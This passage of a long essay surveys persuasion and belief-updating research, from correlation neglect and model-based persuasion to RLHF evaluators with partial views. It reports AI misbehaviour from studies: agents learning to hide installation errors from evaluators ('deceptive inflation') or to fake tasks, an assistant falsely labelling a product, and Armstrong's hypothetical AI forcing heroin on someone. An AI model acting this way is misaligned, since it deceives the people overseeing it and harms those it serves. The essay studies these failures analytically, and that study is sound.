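Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a sender who can use as many signals as he wants can make a person who treats related signals as independent believe almost anything, whatever the truth. In one of their examples, a claim is equally likely to be true or false. A malicious sender wants her probability for it to be at least 2/3 when it is false and at most 1/3 when it is true. With a single signal, he can fool her at most a third of the time. Sending her copies of one weaker signal helps, because she counts each copy as new evidence. With two copies he fools her 41%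 of the time, but copying alone can never get him beyond 50%, because a signal that supports the claim has to be more common when the claim is true.

To do better, the sender has to make his signals disagree in a planned way. Suppose he uses three signals, each of which is correct two-thirds of the time. When the claim is true, all three signals support it half the time, and the other half, one supports it and two oppose it. When the claim is false, he does the reverse. Each signal is still correct with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so she would find nothing wrong if she checked any of them separately. But he fools her half the time, because when the signals split two to one, she follows the majority and gives the claim a probability of 1/3 if it is true or 2/3 if it is false.

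Someone who knew the pattern would always learn the truth from these signals, because a unanimous verdict is always correct and a two-to-one verdict is always wrong.

A manipulator with ten signals, each correct 60% of the time, can fool a person two-thirds of the time if she treats the signals as independent. When the claim is true, he makes four signals support it and six oppose it two-thirds of the time, and makes all ten support it the rest of the time. If the signals were independent, a four-to-six split would be 2.25 times as likely when the claim was false, so her belief in the claim falls from 0.5 to about 0.31. His chance of fooling her approaches 1 as he uses more signals and makes each one less accurate.

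Levy and colleagues describe this as a worst case, in which the sender can design every signal in advance and the receiver never suspects that the signals are connected. They cite several experiments as evidence that people do make this mistake, including one by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019), along with a study by Pietro Ortoleva and Erik Snowberg (2015) of how the mistake shapes political views.

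De Clippel and Zhang's method doesn't cover correlation neglect. Two copies of the weak result justify the same correct posterior as one copy, 0.45, but someone with correlation neglect ends up with different beliefs in the two cases, so no fixed distortion $D$ can describe her. The number of signals also matters for the biased receivers in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), but they misread even a single signal, and the order in which signals arrive affects their final beliefs. Someone with correlation neglect updates correctly by Bayes' rule on a single signal, and the order of signals doesn't affect her beliefs.

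### Supplying an interpretation

A persuader can also mislead someone without showing her anything new, by telling her how to interpret what she already knows. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) describes an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. His first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, she considered every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. The same rate in fact applied to all five companies, so she should give the sixth a 4/7 chance of success, about 57%.

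The entrepreneur says that he learned from his early failures, so only the last three companies count. On this interpretation, the sixth has a 4/5 chance. He can't change the record, but he can offer her an account that fits it better. Two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 1/60 if his success rate never changed, and 1/12 if it started afresh after the second company. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever interpretation makes the data most likely, given their prior $\mu_0$. In symbols, she picks the model $m$ with the largest

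$$\Pr(h\mid m)=\int \pi_m(h\mid\omega)\,d\mu_0(\omega),$$

where $h$ is the record and $\pi_m(h\mid\omega)$ is its probability in state $\omega$ according to the model. The entrepreneur's story fits five times as well as the truth, so she believes it. If the investment would gain her 30,000 dollars or lose her 70,000, she needs a 70% chance of success, and now makes it. By the correct probability, she loses nearly 13,000 dollars on average.

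A Bayesian would already have assigned some probability to entrepreneurs changing, and she would remember that the change could have come at any of four points in the record. If she had given a change a 10% chance, divided equally among the four points, she would raise this to 20% after seeing the record and give the sixth company a 61% chance of success. The entrepreneur gets his listener to 80% because he chose the point of change after seeing the results, and she doesn't allow for that. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare this to the trouble social scientists have guarding against hypotheses picked to suit the data.

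The listener's demand for a good fit limits what a persuader can convince her of. An interpretation can multiply her prior probability for a state by at most $1/\Pr(h\mid m)$, where $\Pr(h\mid m)$ is the probability it gives the data, because $\pi_m(h\mid\omega)$ can't be more than 1. If her own interpretation gave the data a probability of 0.75, she will only accept a rival that gives them at least that, so it can raise her probability for any state by at most a third. This is why nobody could use one made free throw to convince her that a basketball player is the next LeBron James. A persuader has much more room with messy records, because even the true interpretation gives them a low probability. A longer record may also help him, since it gives him more points at which to claim that everything changed.

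Competition between persuaders doesn't reliably protect the person they are trying to persuade. Each persuader wants to offer the story that best fits the data, but a story that fits very well implies that the data are unsurprising and should hardly change her mind. The data may then affect her beliefs too little. An adviser who wants her to reach the right belief can do better with a false story that leads to it than with the true one, because a rival can easily find a story that fits the data better than the true one does.

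Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on a listener's welfare into two parts. She may gain by replacing her old interpretation with the true one, which they call the information component. She may then lose by adopting the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one, which they call the framing component. The framing component can't be positive on average, because no interpretation does better than the true one when welfare is measured using the true probabilities. If she already had the true interpretation, persuasion can only hurt her.

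These results assume that the person being persuaded can't invent interpretations herself and doesn't distrust those offered by interested parties. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results stay much the same if she is more sceptical of biased persuaders, or if she averages over interpretations instead of picking the best.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies stories about what causes what. Suppose a sender wants to convince someone that two things are connected only through other causes, when in fact one of them affects the other. He can't prove his false claim, so a sophisticated receiver will not believe him. A naive receiver may believe him if she is wrong about something else, even if she starts out right about the link. For example, she might correctly believe that a factory's smoke causes coughs and wrongly believe that it also kills the local trees. The owner shows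 that a beetle is killing the trees, then offers her a complete new account in which the coughs come from pollen. *Causal Persuasion* calls this "persuasion by nitpicking". The new account still has to be consistent with the data.

### Arguments and limited computation

Probability theory assumes that a person is *logically omniscient*, meaning that she already sees everything that follows from what she knows. An argument can only point out consequences of facts she already has, so it can't teach her anything, and a misleading argument can't harm her. The laboratory's salesman might say that positive results are 25% more common among people for whom the supplement works. This is true, since the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, but she already knew both figures, so her probability that the supplement works stays at 0.45. A real customer might hear "25%" and raise that probability to 0.6.

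Misleading arguments work only on someone whose reasoning has limits. She can't protect herself by ignoring all arguments, because good ones would correct her mistakes. She could try to account for a seller's choice of which arguments to make. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* shows that doing so can reverse an argument's effect. If she thinks she is hearing the best argument for a claim and it is weak, she should become less confident in the claim.

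Suppose each argument for the supplement is strong, fair or worthless, with these probabilities.

| | Strong | Fair | Worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| If it works | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| If it doesn't | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If she came across a fair argument by chance, it would raise her probability that the supplement works from 0.4 to 0.47. But if the seller has three arguments and always presents the strongest, a fair one means that he has no strong ones. The probability that the best of his three arguments is only fair is 0.6³ − 0.2³ = 0.208 if the supplement works and 0.9³ − 0.6³ = 0.513 if it doesn't, so her probability that it works should fall to 0.21.

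She could do this calculation because she knew how many arguments he had and how he chose among them. In general, she has to respond both to what he says and to the fact that he said it, and the second requires her to know why he said it. If he is planning a long conversation, in the worst case she would have to work out everything he will say later. Even if her hypotheses include the right theory of him, she may be unable to compute what it predicts. Unlike someone who is strategically naive, a person with limited computation may know the sender's policy exactly and still be unable to work out what his words imply.

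Senders have limits too, and *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that the computation needed to produce persuasive messages is an important part of what makes persuasion hard. A lawyer can take weeks to find an argument that a juror follows in a minute, so anything that makes the search easier helps the lawyer more than the juror.

### Ambiguous evidence

Everyone discussed so far in this section has made a mistake or lacked the capacity to avoid one. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that even rational people's opinions can move in a predictable direction when their evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that it is hard to know how you should react to it. His essay in Phenomenal World gives the example of a fair coin. If you know only that someone has flipped it, you should obviously be 50% sure that it landed heads. But suppose he then grins slightly and says you might want to think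 about heads. He may be giving you a hint, trying to trick you, or expecting you to suspect a trick.

The averaging property rules out predictable shifts of opinion. Dorst replies that the assumptions behind it also imply that a rational person can never doubt whether she has been rational. He thinks such doubts are sometimes reasonable, so he rejects the assumptions. He also argues that information can remain valuable without those assumptions.

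The earlier case of the man who may be an old friend shows how. Looking at him raises your probability that he is your friend from 0.5 to 0.75 on average, so the property fails. But you can't lose by looking. If he is a stranger, your belief doesn't change, so you do what you would have done anyway. If he is your friend, you learn that and can act on it. Huttegger's result that some decision must get worse when the property fails can't apply to people who are unsure of their own probabilities, as you are here. If you knew that you were still at 0.5 after looking, you could work out that he was a stranger.

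A sender may be able to do harm by repeating this kind of shift. Suppose the supplement's manufacturer gives the woman ten studies that found no benefit and invites her to look for flaws. Each study has an even chance of containing one. If there is a flaw, she sees it. If there isn't, she wonders whether she has missed something and still puts the chance of a flaw at 0.5. For any single study she can't lose by looking, just as you couldn't lose by looking at the man. But on average she will find five flaws and, because she still suspects the other five studies, will estimate that 7.5 of the ten are flawed.

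Suppose that buying the supplement is worth 1 dollar to her for every flawed study, minus 7 dollars. Before she looks at the studies, she expects to lose 2 dollars by buying, so she wouldn't. After looking, she buys whenever she has found at least five flaws, which happens 62% of the time, and she loses 63 cents on average. She underreacts to each study in which she finds nothing, but the theorem about underreactors doesn't apply to her, because her beliefs about all ten studies together don't lie on the line between her prior and the truth.

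Critics would say that she isn't rational, because she should notice that she found nothing and draw the obvious conclusion. They also object that if rational people could shift their own opinions this way, they could do it on purpose. Someone who wanted to feel popular could arrange to get evidence that his colleagues like him, whether or not they do. Since this doesn't look like a rational way to inquire, some philosophers conclude that a rational person must always be able to tell what her evidence is. Dorst sees less of a problem, since he thinks people often know which way their own choices will push their opinions. The dispute is mostly about whether the woman who stays at 0.5 and loses 63 cents is being reasonably modest about her ability to spot flaws or failing to use evidence she has.

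## People who choose with random errors

A person can draw the right conclusion from her evidence and still pick the wrong option. Suppose the woman now chooses between two supplements, A and B. She knows that A is better for her by either 2 or 10 dollars and thinks both equally likely, so on average A is worth 6 dollars more. She will usually buy A, but sometimes she is in a hurry or misreads a label and takes home B.

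Modellers usually represent such slips with *Boltzmann choice*, in which she chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected utility $U$:

$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,U(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,U(b))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliable she is. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes close to always choosing the best action. She makes expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. If $\beta$ is 0.5 per dollar, she picks A 95% of the time when she thinks it is 6 dollars better, but only 73% of the time when she thinks it is 2 dollars better.

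Reward learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they choose, usually models people as Boltzmann choosers. A perfect chooser would pick A every time, whether it was better by 2 dollars or by 10, so her choices would show only which option she preferred. How often a Boltzmann chooser picks A also shows how much she prefers it. If she picks A 73% of the time, the logarithm of the odds is about 1, and dividing by $\beta$ (here 0.5 per dollar) gives a difference of 2 dollars. The model also allows for mistakes, whereas an algorithm that assumed perfect choice would have to conclude from a single purchase of B that B was at least as good as A.

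### News that makes the choice harder

Let $x$ be the amount by which she expects A to be better. Measured from what she would get with B, her average payoff is

$$\frac{x}{1+\exp(-\beta x)}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$ and an expected difference of 6 dollars, she gets about 5.72 dollars on average. A pharmacist then tells her truthfully whether the difference is 2 dollars or 10. If it is 2 she gets 1.46 on average, and if it is 10 she gets 9.93, so before he speaks she should expect about 5.70. His information is free and accurate, but it lowers her expected gain by almost 2 cents.

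The loss comes from how the news changes how often she makes mistakes. When she learns the difference is only 2 dollars, she becomes more careless and loses 44 cents on average. When she learns it is 10 dollars, she becomes more careful, but she was already choosing A 95% of the time, so she gains only 41 cents on average.

Both proofs of Good's theorem fail here. She can't ignore the pharmacist, because her error rate depends on what she now believes. Her payoff is also no longer a convex function of her beliefs. Its graph curves upwards near $x=0$ but downwards once $\beta|x|$ passes about 2.4, which for her is a difference of 4.80 dollars.

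The size of the effect depends on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Payoff if she knows only the average | Payoff if the pharmacist tells her | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.61 | 5.00 | +0.39 |
| 0.5 | 5.72 | 5.70 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 5.99 | 5.88 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.98 | −0.02 |

Surprisingly, the information helps the most error-prone person. Emmons and colleagues prove that this is general, since for small enough $\beta$ information never lowers a Boltzmann chooser's payoff in a single decision. For large enough $\beta$ it does lower it, provided that the news never changes which option is best. (Their printed statement of this second result has the inequality the wrong way round, but the proof argues for this version.)

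These losses are small. With two options, information costs her at most about $0.28/\beta$ on average, which is 56 cents when $\beta=0.5$. But a seller might still be able to use them. If she knows only the average difference, she buys B 4.7% of the time. If B's manufacturer pays the pharmacist to tell her the exact difference, she buys it 13.8% of the time, so true information nearly triples his sales of an inferior product.

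### Assistants that hide things

An AI assistant that shared her interests exactly would have a reason to keep the pharmacist's news from her. Emmons and colleagues study when this happens in assistance games where the human and the assistant each see only part of the world.

They call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal in Blackwell's sense. Examples include deleting a warning and showing a summary when the assistant could have shown the whole document. They find three reasons an assistant that shares the human's goals might do this.

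The assistant may have *private information*. Suppose a user asks her computer to list the available versions of some software. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other programs, but it can only remove items from the list. Its best policy is to remove every version that won't work, so that any version she picks will work. With the full list, she might have picked one that didn't.

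If the assistant could tell her which versions work, it wouldn't need to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal solution without interfering actions always exists when the assistant has a free and unlimited channel to the human. The same is true if the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

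The assistant may also hide information to learn what the human wants. In another example, a user is choosing between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about who made the ordinary ones. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for her, but both of today's computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant therefore falsely labels one as a graphics machine and watches which she picks. If she wants a graphics machine, the label means she gets her favourite manufacturer only half the time, so she loses half a point on average. The later choice is worth 10 points if the assistant gets it right and nothing if it gets it wrong, so if the assistant would have had to guess, the trick gains her 5 points on average.

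In principle she could use her choice to tell the assistant what it needed to know, for example by picking the first computer to mean "graphics", but they would have to agree on this code in advance. She could also just tell it directly. The incentive disappears if they can communicate freely.

The last reason is human error. Emmons and colleagues imagine someone choosing between two settings for a command. The better setting is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 0. A long manual would tell her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. If she chooses with random errors at $\beta=1$, she gets 3.86 on average from the manual and 3.93 from the summary. The paper partly attributes this to people being more likely to misread a complicated manual, but the formula for her choices doesn't include length or difficulty.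 A one-line manual would lead to the same result, because the manual does worse only by sometimes telling her that the choice matters little, which makes her more likely to pick the wrong setting.

### What changes if she knows the policy

The list of software versions is consistent with Good's theorem, even though the best assistant shortens it. The shortened list gives the user less information only when considered by itself. If she knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she can infer that the remaining ones will, which she couldn't learn from the full list.

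Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies instead of single actions. An assistant interferes at the policy level if another policy with the same effects on the world would have been more informative to someone who knew the assistant's policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant, without this kind of interference.

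The proof uses the same idea as Blackwell's theorem. It takes any optimal pair in which the assistant's policy interferes and replaces that policy with a more informative one. The human can mentally garble the more informative signal and act as before, so the new pair does just as well. These replacements might never end, so the proof uses an optimal policy that leaves the least uncertainty about the world.

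This restores the classic result for two parties who want the same thing. The woman selling her car to a dealer could lose by being informed because he reacted against her interests, but here nobody does. The result also requires the human to play optimally, because she has to know the assistant's policy and garble signals without error. Someone who makes random errors can't garble signals that reliably.

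Knowledge of the policy is also why they write about "interference" and not "deception". A user who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs when the assistant hides things, though she will be less certain. She doesn't need to know the policy exactly, as long as her probabilities for the possible policies are calibrated. Without this knowledge, she is in the same position as the customer who trusts a lying laboratory, and interference can deceive her.

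### A simulation with five products

To see how these reasons trade off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The human sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for some of them and can hide any number of products. The human then chooses by the Boltzmann rule, using only the first number.

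If the assistant can see the second number for two of the products, we can calculate the exact average payoff for a human who chooses at random and for one who never makes errors.

| Products hidden | Human chooses at random | Human always picks the highest number she sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

When she chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products and so make the choice for her, although it has seen only two numbers and she has seen five. When she never errs, it should hide only one, because hiding more wastes what she knows. Simulations with 30,000 trials per setting show the same pattern between these extremes. They also show that an assistant with no private information should hide nothing, and that it should hide more as it learns more.

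In this game, less reliable people benefit from having more hidden from them, while the pharmacist's news helped only the least reliable person in the table. The results differ because the assistant steers people away from bad products, whereas the pharmacist only said how much better the good one was. So a designer can't conclude that someone should get less information just because she is unreliable. The players were also simulated, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests on real people to future work.

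### Evaluators who see only part of the work

Many developers train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs and say which they prefer, an algorithm infers a reward function from these comparisons, and the developers train the system to maximise it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if the people comparing outputs can't see everything the system did.

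In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the human evaluator sees only a log. If the installation fails, an error message appears in the log, unless the agent has suppressed error messages. A log that doesn't mention the installation could therefore mean that the agent skipped the job, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the failure. Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6 points, a visible failure −4, a hidden failure −5 and skipping the job 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. When the log doesn't mention the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she rates the log at −1 on average.

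| Agent's policy | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the installation | 0 | −1 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Training will therefore teach the agent to hide errors. This would change only if the evaluator believed that more than 80% of silent logs hid a failure. Lang and colleagues calculate a similar threshold for their own version, and the agents they trained changed their behaviour exactly where predicted.

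They call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it if the evaluator overestimates its results more than she would overestimate those of the truly best policy, and if it also looks better to her than that policy does. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work in order to correct an underestimate of it. In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Filan, Emmons compares this to a child who has to clean the house and keeps carrying his broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television. They learn that he is cleaning, but would rather not have been interrupted.

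Lang and colleagues prove that if training produces a policy that isn't truly best, and would not favour the best one, then the trained policy must show at least one of these faults. Any policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the evaluator's average overestimate minus her average underestimate. The trained policy looks better than the best one but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. The evaluator must therefore overestimate the trained policy more than the best one, or underestimate it less.

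Both definitions need a baseline, and Emmons tells Filan that choosing one was difficult. An agent that does nothing leaves you worse informed than one that reads you the phone book, but nobody would say that it had deceived you. Emmons and his coauthors chose the best policy for the task as the baseline. They considered letting readers supply their own, but decided that this could change the meaning of the definitions too much. The definitions also ignore what goes on inside the agent. An agent can meet them without planning to mislead anyone, because trial and error will lead it to hide errors if the evaluator rewards the result.

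### Which harm comes from noise

The evaluators in this model choose between outputs by the Boltzmann rule, so they make random mistakes, and they may also have wrong beliefs about what they can't see.

The random mistakes average out over many comparisons. If an evaluator could see everything, an algorithm with enough of her comparisons could work out the difference in value between any two outputs, just as we can infer from a 73% share that A is worth 2 dollars more than B. When she sees only part of the work, the same calculation recovers what she *believes* each output is worth. The missing 0.5 points in the table therefore come entirely from what she believes about silent logs. The woman in the pharmacy was worse off for her mistakes because she had to live with each choice, but the algorithm only has to learn from the average.

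Correcting the evaluator's beliefs would remove the harm. Lang and colleagues prove that if she knew the agent's policy and reasoned correctly, its average rating would equal its true value. In the example, if she knew that the agent always hid its failures, she would rate a silent log at −5, and that policy would get 0.5, its true value. Her mistake is therefore strategic naivety, the same mistake made by the woman who trusted the supplement seller. It is harder to avoid here because training keeps changing the policy in response to her ratings. Lang and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that she knows the policy.

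Harm can also arise because the evaluator sees too little, even if she chooses without random errors and has correct beliefs. Suppose an agent can try a task honestly, fake it, or decline. An honest attempt usually succeeds, which looks the same to her as faking, but occasionally fails, which looks the same as declining. However she rates these two results, honest work never scores higher than both alternatives. If she prefers apparent success, faking produces it more reliably. If she prefers to see the agent decline, it will always decline.

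All this assumes that the evaluator makes random errors around a stable preference. Lang and colleagues admit that people don't choose this way, but they regard the assumption as optimistic, since real evaluators will probably cause problems at least as bad. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared texts, and the experimenter then secretly swapped some of their answers. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This suggests that they may not have had stable preferences for the algorithm to recover. It doesn't show that their original answers were wrong, since they may just not have remembered them or cared much.

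The difference between random and systematic errors also matters in *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable agent will end up reporting what the evaluator would believe instead of what is true. A habit of trusting silent logs creates such a pattern, which purely random errors lack.

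### Modelling what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues show that developers who knew what the evaluator believed about each log could sometimes work out what she wants, but that at other times several reward functions would have produced exactly the same comparisons. In the installation example, a success looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so her choices can reveal only the average value she gives to the two cases. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, an algorithm that was given her beliefs found the best policy three times, while the ordinary method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the theory left more than one possible answer.

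An evaluator doesn't have a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log, and nobody could write them all down if she did. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suppose instead that she thinks in terms of *features*, such as "the robot is holding the ball", and believes that each is present to some degree. In a well-known early experiment, evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand and thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. An algorithm that accounted for this mistake could attribute their approval to the grasp they thought they saw.

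Her ratings are still ambiguous if her beliefs don't vary enough. Suppose that whenever she thinks the robot is holding the ball, she also thinks it is being gentle. Her ratings then show only how much she likes the two together. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when her beliefs, across everything she might see, span (in the linear algebra sense) all the combinations of features that can occur.

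The developers also don't need to know her beliefs exactly. A model is enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every set of values and ratings compatible with her real beliefs. Lang and Forré propose building such a model from the internal features of large AI models, but they haven't tested this. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to open-ended tasks in ordinary language. They instead train a second AI system to inspect the agent's full record.

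### Withholding for her own good

An assistant that shares a person's goals has no motive to harm her, but if she makes random errors in her choices, it may have a reason to mislead her for her own benefit.

The woman with $\beta=0.5$ is again choosing between A and B. An assistant that knows the true difference could follow any of these policies.

| Assistant's policy | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
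| Always tell her the difference | 5.70 |
| Never tell her | 5.72 |
| Tell her if it is 10 dollars, stay silent if it is 2, while she reads nothing into silence | 5.92 |
| Always tell her it is 100 dollars, while she believes it | 6.00 |

By her payoff alone, the best policy is an outrageous lie. It makes her so careful that she never buys B.

None of these policies harms her, so none is manipulation under a definition that requires harm. But they differ in how much they depend on secrecy. The assistant can announce that it never reveals the difference without making her worse off, because she learns nothing from its silence. If it announced that it was silent only about small differences, she would know from its silence that the difference was 2 dollars, and she would be back at 5.70. The lie works only if she believes it. I would call the second policy help, so long as the assistant is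 open about it, and the last two manipulation, even though they leave her better off. This follows Carroll and colleagues, who think that manipulation probably requires covertness and are less sure that it requires harm.

Help can become paternalism if she wants the information and the assistant refuses to give it because it thinks she will use it badly. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell people when they are withholding something and let them override it. This is also the simplest way to learn whether she agrees, but the Boltzmann model makes her answer hard to interpret. Not having the information is worth only 2 cents more to her than having it, so a Boltzmann chooser would ask the assistant to withhold it barely more than half the time.

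The assistant also has to know what she will use the information for. If A costs 4 dollars more than B, A is either 2 dollars worse for her or 6 dollars better, and knowing which is true is worth about 1.13 dollars to her. Someone who thinks A is 100 dollars better would pay far too much to get it. The policies in the table look good partly because the model gives her only one decision to make.

The assistant also has to know how unreliable she is. An assistant that thinks her $\beta$ is 1 will withhold the difference to save her 10 cents. If her $\beta$ is really 0.2, this will cost her 39 cents. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports on an assistant that learned to help people build things in Minecraft by solving an assistance game. The paper makes the general point that such games need an accurate model of the human, and that an assistant without one could do badly with real people.

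An AI adviser can have reasons to withhold information that don't depend on the errors of the person it advises. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes contests between an attacker and a defender who both hear whatever the adviser discloses. In some of these, the adviser can give the defender as much help as possible without helping the attacker only if it reveals part of what it knows and withholds the rest. Even a defender who never made mistakes would want this, so the withholding isn't paternalistic.

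The case for withholding things from the woman in the pharmacy depends on treating her purchases of B as mistakes. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula for people who don't make mistakes. In his version, each option has extra appeal that the chooser knows about and the modeller doesn't. Perhaps she sometimes buys B because she likes the taste. Her payoff then includes the taste, and its average is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+\exp(\beta x))$, which is convex, so information can't hurt her. With the same numbers, she averages 6.32 if the pharmacist tells her the difference and 6.10 if he doesn't. She buys B equally often in both versions, so an assistant that knows only how often she buys it can't tell whether withholding the difference will prevent her mistakes or make her ignore her tastes.

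## People whose preferences change under influence

Good's theorem applies the same utility function before and after a person receives a signal. Suppose the supplement's manufacturer gives up on tests and offers the woman a free trial instead. The trial is too short to show whether the supplement works, so she still gives it a 0.4 probability of working, and buying it still has an expected payoff of −2 dollars. But by the end of the trial she has come to enjoy taking it, and the enjoyment is worth 3 dollars to her. Buying now has an expected payoff of 1 dollar, so she buys it.

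She is 2 dollars worse off by her old tastes and 1 dollar better off by her new ones. Nobody lied to her and she made no mistake, so whether the manufacturer harmed her depends on which set of tastes we use to judge.

### Economists who keep tastes fixed

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. They attributed apparent changes in taste to changes in "consumption capital", the skills and habits that a person builds up by consuming something. On this view, someone who has heard a lot of opera gets more out of the next performance, but her underlying tastes are the same as before.

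For the woman and her supplement, this means using one utility function with an extra input $k$, which is 0 before the trial and 1 after it. Then $u(\text{buy},0)=-2$, $u(\text{buy},1)=1$, and not buying is worth 0 either way. In this model, the trial gives her capital, much as a free music lesson would, and leaves her 1 dollar better off. The trial counts as a change to her payoffs, because the model by definition rules out changing a person's preferences, one of the four routes of influence.

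An article in Mises Daily complains that Stigler and Becker "define changes in taste out of existence". They did so because an economist who may say that tastes changed can explain any purchase after the fact, and they thought such explanations disguised failures of analysis. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, report that later writers have read the 1977 paper as claiming either that preferences really are stable, or only that explanations with stable preferences are simpler and therefore better. Even if the second claim is true, it doesn't tell us whether the trial was good for her.

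A model with fixed tastes can also represent some harm. Suppose the trial had given her a craving instead of a pleasure, so that afterwards buying was worth −2 dollars and going without was worth −3. She would still buy, and by the same margin of 1 dollar, but measured by her single utility function she would be 2 dollars worse off than when she began. A modeller who saw only her purchases couldn't distinguish the craving from the pleasure.

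If she had foreseen the craving, she would have refused the trial. In the theory of rational addiction that Becker later developed with Kevin Murphy, people foresee such cravings and take up a habit only if it looks worthwhile over their whole lives. With fixed tastes, then, the manufacturer can harm her only if she misjudges what the trial will do or he forces it on her.

### Advertising judged by the tastes it creates

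In *Advertising and Welfare* (1978), Dixit and Norman let advertising change what people want. They found that firms in a market do too much of this advertising, even judged by people's tastes afterwards and even counting the firms' extra profits as a benefit.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 bottles at 10 dollars each, and each costs 4 dollars to make. After an advertising campaign he sells 110 bottles at 11 dollars, so his profit before paying for the campaign rises from 600 to 770 dollars. With their new tastes, buyers value each of the ten extra bottles at slightly more than 11 dollars, so making and selling them creates a gain of a little over 70 dollars. The other 100 dollars of extra profit come from charging an extra dollar for bottles that people would have bought anyway. If the campaign costs 120 dollars, he profits from running it, but it wastes about 50 dollars even when judged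 by the tastes it creates.

Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, replied that this reasoning fails when there is more than one consumer, because it assumes that the original 100 bottles were already going to the people who would value them most after the campaign. Suppose the campaign leaves one regular customer valuing a bottle at 10.50, so that he drops out at the new price, while a woman who had never bought one now values it at 15. If she gets his bottle, there is a gain of 4.50 that Dixit and Norman leave out.

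Becker and Murphy explained advertising without assuming that it changes people's tastes. According to *Accounting for Tastes*, a Chicago Booth article about Becker's book of the same name, they treated advertisements and the products they promote as complements, which are goods that make each other more valuable, like gin and tonic. An advertisement then makes the product more valuable to a person whose tastes stay the same.

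Judging an advertisement by the tastes people have after seeing it favors the advertiser, so a finding of harm by that standard is hard to dismiss. By that standard, the woman who took the trial was not harmed, because she lost something only according to her old tastes.

### Treating a new preference as evidence

A person's behaviour might also reveal a preference she had all along, as assistance games assume. An assistant that saw the woman buy the supplement after the trial would conclude that she had always been someone who would like it once she tried it.

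Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn human values, gives an example of where this can lead. An AI system can either force heroin on a person or leave her alone, and then it observes whether she seeks out heroin or avoids it. It assumes that she has fixed preferences and acts on them rationally. At first it is more than 90% sure that she would rather not have heroin, so it leaves her alone.

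Then the AI learns how people react. If it forces heroin on her, she will desperately seek out more, and if it doesn't, she will mildly avoid the drug. The only fixed preference that fits both facts is that she strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on her and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. By that preference, forcing heroin on her scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on her.

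The AI assumes it can't influence her preferences, yet it behaves exactly like a system trying to make her easier to satisfy. More data won't correct this, because a complicated enough fixed preference can fit any pattern of behaviour. A better understanding of people only made the AI more dangerous. Still, inferring a fixed preference is sometimes reasonable. One reader of the example pointed out that a person given a single sock will look for another, and nobody would say the first sock had corrupted her.

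Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask what would stop a system from influencing what it learns when it must learn its goal while pursuing it. In their main example, a child will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor, which is harder, is worth 1. If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her goal by choosing whom to ask, so she asks her mother.

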